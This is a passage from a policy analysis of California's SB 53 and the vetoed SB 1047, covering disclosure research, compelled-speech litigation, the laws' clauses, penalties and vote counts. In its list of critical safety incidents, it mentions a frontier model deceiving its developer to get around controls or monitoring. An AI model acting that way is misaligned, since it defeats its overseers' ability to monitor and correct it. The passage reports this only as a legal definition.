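Disclosure can therefore protect strangers, at least when investors or managers care about the figures. Mine owners report the number of violations and factory owners report tonnes of gas, but nobody has a comparable unit for the chance that an AI model will help someone kill 50 people.

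### Disclosures that go unread or backfire

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) made the broadest case against disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argued that a mandate works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and recipients read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step often fails. Lawmakers like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, so they add more after each scandal. Each new notice then leaves people with less attention for the others.

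In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider were mainly writing about ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as patients and borrowers. Their criticism seriously weakens the case for SB 53 as a way to inform consumers, but it applies less if the intended readers are regulators, researchers, journalists and large business customers, who have reason to read a long technical document and may know how to use it.

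Companies can game what they publish even when their readers are skilled. New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart-bypass patients by hospital and surgeon. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those two states with those in other states. They found that the reports led hospitals and surgeons to operate on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. An AI developer might likewise favour safety tests that its models are likely to pass.

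### What makes employees speak up

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

Financial rewards made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. This matters most in industries such as health care, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in such industries, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Their share of the cases did not rise after Congress strengthened legal protection for corporate whistleblowers in 2002.

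Employees also had good reason to keep quiet. In 82 percent of the cases with a named whistleblower, the person was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them, so on this evidence it may produce fewer reports than the reward that Burtell and Mahmood propose. The comparison is imperfect because the study covered only frauds that came to light, and because the industries differ. An employee who reports fraud can also point to false invoices or accounts, while someone worried about an AI model may have only a disputed test result.

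### How a safety policy compares

The disclosures that changed behaviour tended to be simple, comparable and checked by an outsider, and they reached someone who could act on them. The table compares a frontier AI framework with two of the disclosures above.

| Condition | Restaurant grade | Company accounts | Frontier AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One letter | Long, with a few headline figures | Long, with technical judgements throughout |
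| Comparable | One scale across the county | Common accounting rules | Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds |
| Checked by an outsider | County inspector | Independent auditor | SB 53 requires no independent audit |
| Reader able to act | Diner at the door | Investor who can sell the shares | Regulator, business customer or a plaintiff's lawyer; people at risk have few options |

A framework is as long as a securities filing but lacks the standard figures and the audit. Critical safety incidents are better suited to comparison because readers can count them, but serious ones may be rare, and a developer that looks harder may find more.

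California could make frameworks easier to compare by requiring every developer to report on the same set categories. It tried this with social media companies, but a federal court blocked the requirement.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship, and business litigators regularly use it to challenge disclosure laws. Gibson Dunn, which represented business groups in a suit against California's climate-reporting laws, said an early win spared companies from being "conscripted into state-sponsored climate advocacy". Free-market critics who worry about state power can make the same argument even if they don't object to the information itself.

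Courts choose among three tests, and their choice often determines the outcome. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests roughly as follows.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
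| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws survive |

Commercial speech means, at its core, an offer to sell something. Courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertising.

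The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a misleading advertisement. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that he would represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. His half-truth would count as fraud under Child's strong standard.

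Lower courts later applied *Zauderer* to cases that involved no deception. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, used it to uphold a local rule about cell phones. Retailers had to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Some judges and businesses want to confine the test to its original purpose of preventing deception. Sokhansanj and Arnold say this is a minority position but could unsettle many disclosure laws if it spread.

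*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) gave challengers another argument. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

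Since then, the Ninth Circuit has treated scientific disagreement as a form of controversy too. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. AI researchers disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk. But those laws made companies repeat a warning, while SB 53 lets a developer describe its view of the danger in its own words.

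### Content moderation and children's safety

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to SB 53 because it concerned companies' reports on their own policies. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued over AB 587, a California law that required social media platforms to report to the state how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Platforms also had to report statistics on the posts they flagged in each category, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* explains.

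A lower court had let AB 587 stand under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, because it considered the reports noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The judges accepted that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies might count as commercial speech. But the law also made companies explain how they handled politically charged categories that the state had chosen. A company would have to reveal its opinions on those subjects even if it had never used the state's terms.

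The same court blocked the part of another California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. It again applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that the law required businesses to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. The duty to assess a risk and explain how to reduce it resembles what SB 53 requires in a frontier AI framework. But a report on whether a model can help build a biological weapon involves much less judgment of other people's speech than the children's reports did, because those dealt with harmful content.

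### Emissions figures and climate forecasts

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit separated factual reports from predictions more clearly than before. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups had challenged two of the state's climate laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 required companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

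The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they concern a company's own operations and matter to investors. The majority wrote that the figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". The court rejected the argument that California should have covered only publicly traded companies. The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the judges did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

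The requirement to report emissions from elsewhere in a company's supply chain failed strict scrutiny, at least for now. Companies would have had to get this data from suppliers or estimate it, and the court thought the data was too weakly connected to investors' decisions.

SB 261 also failed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their business plans. The court saw these as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, which companies would have had to give within a framework the state prescribed. This preliminary ruling decided which claims were likely to succeed, and a trial could still change the outcome.

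California also argued that some companies misled the public by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible, and that emissions reports would help prevent this. The court's response bears directly on the case for SB 53. It looked for proof rather than assuming the argument held for either set of emissions figures, and found that the record did not show companies routinely making misleading claims about climate change. A legislature that justifies a disclosure law as a way to prevent deception therefore needs evidence that deception is occurring.

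### xAI's suit over training data

The first big test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026.

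Musk's AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued three days earlier. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. Musk had supported SB 1047, so the suit is weak evidence of a free-market objection to regulation in general.

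On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case went ahead. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. A customer might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. xAI said California's real aim was to influence what xAI's models say, citing a passage about biased data. Bernal replied that the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute showed such an aim.

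Of the two tests for commercial speech, Bernal applied the stricter, *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy *Zauderer*, but the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases of misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting. California still won at this stage. But Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", since later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law demanded too much.

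He also rejected the vagueness claim for now. He thought that "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but that the list of topics explained it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and is asking for strict scrutiny. Two groups filed briefs for California in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compared the summaries to an ingredient label and called disclosure the "lightest touch" form of regulation. It argued that the Ninth Circuit's own precedents extend *Zauderer* beyond deception, and noted that xAI had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported a relaxed test (*xAI v. Bonta*, Knight Institute, 2026).

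At the appeal hearing on 18 November 2026, one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Bernal has paused the case in his court, and AB 2013 remains in force. A win for xAI at this stage would give it only temporary relief.

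The judges' reasoning could matter more than who wins. If they struck down AB 2013 for being too vague or for taking trade secrets, other AI disclosure laws would probably be safe. A broad ruling that it unconstitutionally compels speech could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. Ben Rashkovich, one of the lawyers behind the nonprofit's brief, expects California to win, but warns that repeated requests for injunctions could leave companies and the public unsure which laws apply.

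### Where this leaves SB 53

No lawsuit against SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. xAI published a frontier AI framework dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013.

If a developer did sue, California would have a practical reason to present SB 53 as a law against deception. Bernal applied a stricter test to AB 2013 partly because it did not target misleading claims. If the Supreme Court ever confined *Zauderer* to deception, only laws with that purpose would keep the lenient test. Fraud also involves a sale, which makes it easier to argue that the required speech is commercial, though that argument is weaker when the risks fall on people outside the sale. The emissions ruling helps California here because the judges accepted both informing investors and reducing pollution as substantial interests.

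However, calling a law anti-fraud is not enough to get it upheld. Even under Ball's federal bill, a court could ask whether a developer's silence had misled anyone. Anthropic's warning to California legislators about competitive pressure gives reason to expect that developers will break promises, but after the climate ruling, California would have a stronger case if it could cite developers that had already misdescribed their safety work.

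The parts of SB 53 also carry different legal risks. Its ban on false statements is the closest to ordinary fraud law, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Incident reports mostly concern past events and go to the government, which makes them more like emissions figures than climate forecasts. A duty to publish an existing safety policy has some support in *X Corp.*, where the court said that existing moderation policies might be commercial speech. The duty to assess catastrophic risks is more open to challenge because it requires predictions and judgements on a disputed subject. California can answer that those judgements concern the developer's own product and that the developer writes them itself.

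Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, tie those facts to a product and avoid imposing the government's view of a contested issue. Following this advice would limit what California can do to make safety policies more comparable. The state could probably require a common format for facts such as the number of incidents or the tests a developer ran, but a common scale for how dangerous each model is would be much harder to defend.

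Whistleblower protection raises few compelled-speech problems, because it lets employees speak without making the company say anything. It could stay in force even if a court struck down the reporting duties, provided the court found that the parts of SB 53 could stand separately. The trial court in the climate case must now decide the same question about SB 253.

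## What SB 53 requires and what SB 1047 would have required

Under a clause near the end of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the rest of the act stays in force if a court strikes down one provision. In the climate case, whether the rest of the law would survive is still an open question. Free-market critics also have reason to judge SB 53's provisions separately, because some require a developer to disclose information, one forbids false statements, and several do neither.

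The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also combined disclosure rules with other duties. It would have required developers to publish a safety protocol and report incidents to the state. SB 53 kept both requirements, added a report for each new model, and left out most of the other duties. A critic who objected less to SB 53 than to SB 1047 may therefore have been reacting to what Senator Wiener removed.

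### The two bills side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive modified versions; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
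| Duties before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and a written safety protocol | None that a developer must meet before training starts |
| Shutdown capability | Required for every copy the developer controls | Not required |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| New regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
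| Penalties and liability | If a violation causes harm or imminent danger, up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30% for later violations; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including some contractors and unpaid advisers, and corporate officers | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
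| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | A plan, if the state funds it | A plan, if the state funds it |

SB 1047 would have held developers to an outside standard by requiring them to take "reasonable care" to avoid making a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was an ex ante rule, meaning it would have governed conduct before any harm occurred. The bill did not define unreasonable risk numerically. According to the copy in AGORA, a court could have considered how good a developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

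SB 1047's shutdown rule covered only models under the developer's control, not copies that other people had downloaded. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the new law, reports that critics called the rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The open-source objection has more force against the bill's duty of care and release ban, because both extended to "derivatives", including copies that other people had modified. A developer that released its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would have had to anticipate what strangers might do with them.

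SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on cloud companies, which SB 53 does not. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work. These duties are hard to defend as protection against fraud, since the cloud company has misled nobody.

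Under SB 1047, the Board of Frontier Models would have approved rules written by the Government Operations Agency, including binding requirements for audits and annual updates to the computing threshold. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them. That offers some reassurance to critics who fear that officials will extend a disclosure law on their own authority. The act's findings are less reassuring, because they state that smaller companies' models may one day need "additional legislation".

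### Sorting the clauses of SB 53

| Clause | Who must comply | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Disclosure |
| Follow the framework | Large frontier developers | Something more: a duty to act |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | Disclosure |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Disclosure, to the state only |
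| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Disclosure, to the state only |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Anti-fraud, broadly defined |
| Leave whistleblowers unpunished | All frontier developers | Something more: a limit on contracts and dismissals |
| Run an anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers | Something more: a required procedure |
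| Adopt no local rules on the same subject | Cities and counties | Something more, though it reduces regulation |
| Plan CalCompute | State agencies | Something more: public spending |

### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. The topics include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

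The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could perhaps write that it uses no outside testers, but it could not publish an empty document, because the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating those risks.

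The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that the law lets the developer choose its standards and methods but then requires it to follow them. (Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report.) A developer that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law even if it admits this openly and deceives nobody.

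"Disclosure-only" describes SB 53 only approximately. The state sets no safety standard of its own, but it requires each large developer to commit to one and then enforces that commitment, whether or not any customer relied on it. Supporters can reply that the state is only holding companies to their word, as it does when it enforces a contract or punishes a broken promise to consumers. But a company normally chooses whether to make a promise, and SB 53 requires large developers to make one.

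The duty matters more when the frameworks are precise. A developer can break a promise of "four weeks of outside testing" much more easily than a promise of "appropriate testing." SB 1047 would have required enough objective detail for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed its protocol. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a cautious company has good reason to write vaguely.

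### What developers must report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

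None of these items is about danger. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

The report SB 53 requires can be a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, so the extra cost to those companies should be small. But readers will have trouble checking the test results, because SB 53 requires only summaries. SB 1047 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

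Transparency reports cover only the models that a company releases. For models it uses internally, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to the office in writing. Three trade groups told the committee that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. Under the act, only staff with a specific need may see the summaries.

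The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

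The last kind is the only one that can occur before anyone is hurt, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights, the theft alone would not count under SB 53, but SB 1047 would have covered it if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins think the high bar will spare companies some work but may leave governments with too little information to deal with future harms.

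A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may accept a federal reporting scheme in place of California's if it is at least as strict, which should appeal to companies and critics who dislike duplicate rules.

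Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see little of them. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information about incidents. Readers may learn how many incidents occurred across the industry, but not which companies had them. Because buyers cannot use this information to choose between developers, the argument from information asymmetry does little to justify the reports, which are useful mainly to the government.

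### False statements

SB 53's false-statement clause prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks.

The clause is broader than ordinary fraud law because the state does not have to show that a customer was cheated or that the developer intended to deceive. It excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

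SB 1047 would have prohibited misleading statements about a safety protocol only if they also violated another state law. SB 53 prohibits them whether or not they violate another law, and it also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Critics who accept few laws beyond those against fraud should find this change the easiest to defend.

The legislature, however, justified the law by finding that "not all developers" report consistently and sufficiently, and that public trust would benefit from more information. It did not find that any developer had misled anyone, so the act's findings provide none of the evidence of deception that the Ninth Circuit looked for in the climate case.

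### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in the same field who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

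If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. That is a heavier burden than usual in civil cases. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees.

The final act does not protect contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them among those protected. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments removed them, which left outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection.

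Three trade groups argued that the new rules were unnecessary because California already protected employees who report a breach of the law. But an employee may see a serious danger that breaks no law, and SB 53 protects covered employees who report one. It also makes the older protection more useful. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have broken any law. Large developers must now follow their frameworks, so employees not covered by SB 53's own protections can report a departure from a framework under the older law.

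Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month. Every quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This clause regulates how a company governs itself and doesn't require it to tell outsiders anything.

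### Local rules and CalCompute

SB 53 overrides any rule that a California city, county or local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Critics who worry about a patchwork of rules have reason to welcome the clause, though it does not affect other states' laws.

CalCompute is harder to defend on limited-government grounds. A 14-member consortium would plan a public cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The clause takes effect only if the state funds it. According to the Senate floor analysis, planning alone would cost about $2.5 million, and the university could face significant costs if it ran the cluster.

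SB 1047 contained much the same plan for CalCompute, so CalCompute cannot explain why anyone would prefer one bill to the other. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the rest of SB 53.

### How the drafts changed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 16 July, analyses the bill's 8 July draft and the amendments Wiener had agreed to make. That draft was the first to include disclosure duties. The final text differs from both the draft and the agreed amendments.

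| | Draft of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million, for the whole bill | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Duty regarding the company's own policy | Write, implement and publish | Write, implement and publish | Write, implement, comply with and publish |
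| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The July amendments made the bill stricter in most respects. They would have required a developer to report to the state the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The staff analysis compared developers who assess themselves to students grading their own exams and concluded that the bill needed outside audits. Few firms were qualified to do them, so the amendments delayed the requirement until 2030. An auditor would then have reported whether a developer had substantially followed its policy, and where the policy was too unclear to tell.

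Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 over the summer, according to successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' legislative tracker. In the next round of changes, they replaced the "safety and security protocol" with the "frontier AI framework" and sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The July version counted a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, but the final act counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury.

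The July text also required developers to describe their policies "in specific detail", a phrase the final act lacks. The July findings warned of a "significant information asymmetry" between companies and the public, which is the economists' main reason for mandatory disclosure. The final act replaces that warning with a sentence about public trust.

Although the September amendments weakened parts of the bill, they also brought smaller frontier developers back into it, with light duties, and added the words "comply with". But the final act gives the state no regular outside check on whether a developer complies, so the Attorney General will have to rely on published reports, whistleblowers and the state's own investigations.

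### The penalty

The act and the Senate floor analysis agree on the cap of $1 million per violation. Summaries that give $10 million probably rely on the July amendments, which had four levels:

| Violation under the July amendments | Highest penalty |
|---|---:|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
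| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million |
| Repeat of a knowing violation with such a risk | $10 million |

The final cap is much lower for the worst conduct but higher for minor mistakes. Under the July amendments, a developer that unknowingly published a report late for the first time, without causing harm, could have avoided a penalty by correcting the error within 30 days. The final act has no such grace period. The penalty must depend on the violation's severity, so a court is unlikely to impose $1 million for a late document. Trade groups nevertheless complained that a "possible paperwork error" could cost that much, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

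SB 1047's penalties could have been far larger. The bill would have covered a model trained from scratch only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million, so the cap for such a model would always have been above $10 million for a first violation and above $30 million for a later one. But these penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to stop.

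### A developer that departs from its framework

Suppose a company had revenue of $600 million in the previous calendar year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer because it used twice the threshold amount of compute. It is also a large frontier developer because its revenue exceeded $500 million, so it must publish a framework.

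In its framework, the company promises four weeks of outside testing before it releases any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its new model fits that description. A competitor then announces a similar product, and the company releases its own after one week of testing.

It has now failed to comply with its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the model harms nobody. What it writes in its transparency report could make matters worse:

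| What the company reports | Violations | Highest total penalty |
|---|---|---:|
| One week of testing, which is true | Departing from the framework | $1 million |
| Nothing about outside testing | Departing from the framework; publishing an incomplete report | $2 million |
| Four weeks of testing, knowing this is false | Departing from the framework; making a false statement | $2 million |

These totals assume that a court counts each failure once. The act does not specify how to count violations, so the Attorney General might argue for a higher count. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though an employee could report the company.

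For a business this size, $1 million is about 15 hours of revenue. If an early release brought in more than that, the fine alone would not deter the company. It might still be deterred by bad publicity or by the prospect of a lawsuit in which its broken promise served as evidence.

The company could also have released the model early lawfully by changing its framework to require one week of testing and publishing the new version with a justification. The act allows 30 days for publication, so the company might have been able to release the model before disclosing the change. A court could decide that a change does not count until it is published, but the text of the act does not settle this.

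If the computing power had cost $150 million, SB 1047 would have covered the model and treated the same decision differently. The company would have broken its duty to carry out its protocol as written, and an auditor would have looked for the lapse. If the model posed an unreasonable risk, releasing it would have been illegal even if the company had rewritten the protocol. The Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached $15 million, or $45 million for a later violation.

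If the company's revenue were $400 million, SB 53 would not require it to have a framework. It would still have to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. But the $1 million penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue the company, but the state would have to find another law to punish it under for a false statement or an unreported incident.

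## How legislators voted on the two bills

A few legislators who voted against SB 1047 in 2024 voted for SB 53 in 2025, as would be expected if the move from safety standards to disclosure had answered free-market objections. But in the Assembly, the lower house, where votes against fell from 16 to 7, Democrats accounted for seven votes of the drop. In the Senate, the final version of SB 53 received only one fewer vote against than SB 1047 had.

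| Vote | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 32–1 (21 May 2024) | 37–0 (28 May 2025) |
| Assembly | 48–16 (28 August 2024) | 59–7 (12 September 2025) |
| Senate, final passage | 30–9 (29 August 2024) | 29–8 (13 September 2025) |

The totals come from two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate voted twice on each bill because it had to approve the Assembly's amendments.

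### Party votes in the Assembly

The official roll calls are in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for SB 1047 and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) for SB 53. Sorted by party, they give these totals:

| | Aye | No | Not voting | Members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Republicans on SB 1047 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Republicans on SB 53 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
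| Democrats on SB 1047 | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Democrats on SB 53 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 60 |

Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for SB 1047. Four Republicans voted for SB 53: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez.

The Assembly vote on SB 53 was 59–7, according to the journal. Some early accounts gave it as 45–7, the figure in the Senate floor analysis, which staff wrote before the roll call was available. The other 14 ayes presumably came from members who added their votes after the first count.

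Republican support rose from 12 percent of the party's members to 20 percent, and opposition fell from 53 percent to 35 percent. Both changes favour the weak form of the claim, that disclosure reduces free-market opposition, although the rise in support amounts to two extra votes. The result counts against the strong form, that disclosure laws win free-market support, because 16 of 20 Republicans did not vote for the bill.

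Republicans could not have changed either outcome, because a bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and Democrats alone supplied more than that both times. Republicans could therefore support or oppose SB 53 according to whether they liked it.

### The same members a year later

An election in November 2024 replaced many members, so the party totals for the two bills cover partly different people. Twelve of the 20 Republicans in the Assembly in September 2025 had also been members when it voted on SB 1047.

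| Position on SB 1047 | Aye on SB 53 | No on SB 53 | Not voting on SB 53 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voted no (8 members) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Did not vote (4 members) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Not yet in the Assembly (8 members) | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Of the eight returning members who had voted against SB 1047, Dixon and Sanchez voted for SB 53. Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Joe Patterson and Tri Ta did not vote. Only Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis voted no again. Both Republican supporters of SB 1047 had left the Assembly.

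The best evidence in the California votes for the weak claim is that six of eight Republicans who had opposed SB 1047 did not oppose SB 53. Turnover cannot explain this change, because these legislators were in office for both votes. Turnover added opposition, since newcomers cast five of the seven votes against SB 53.

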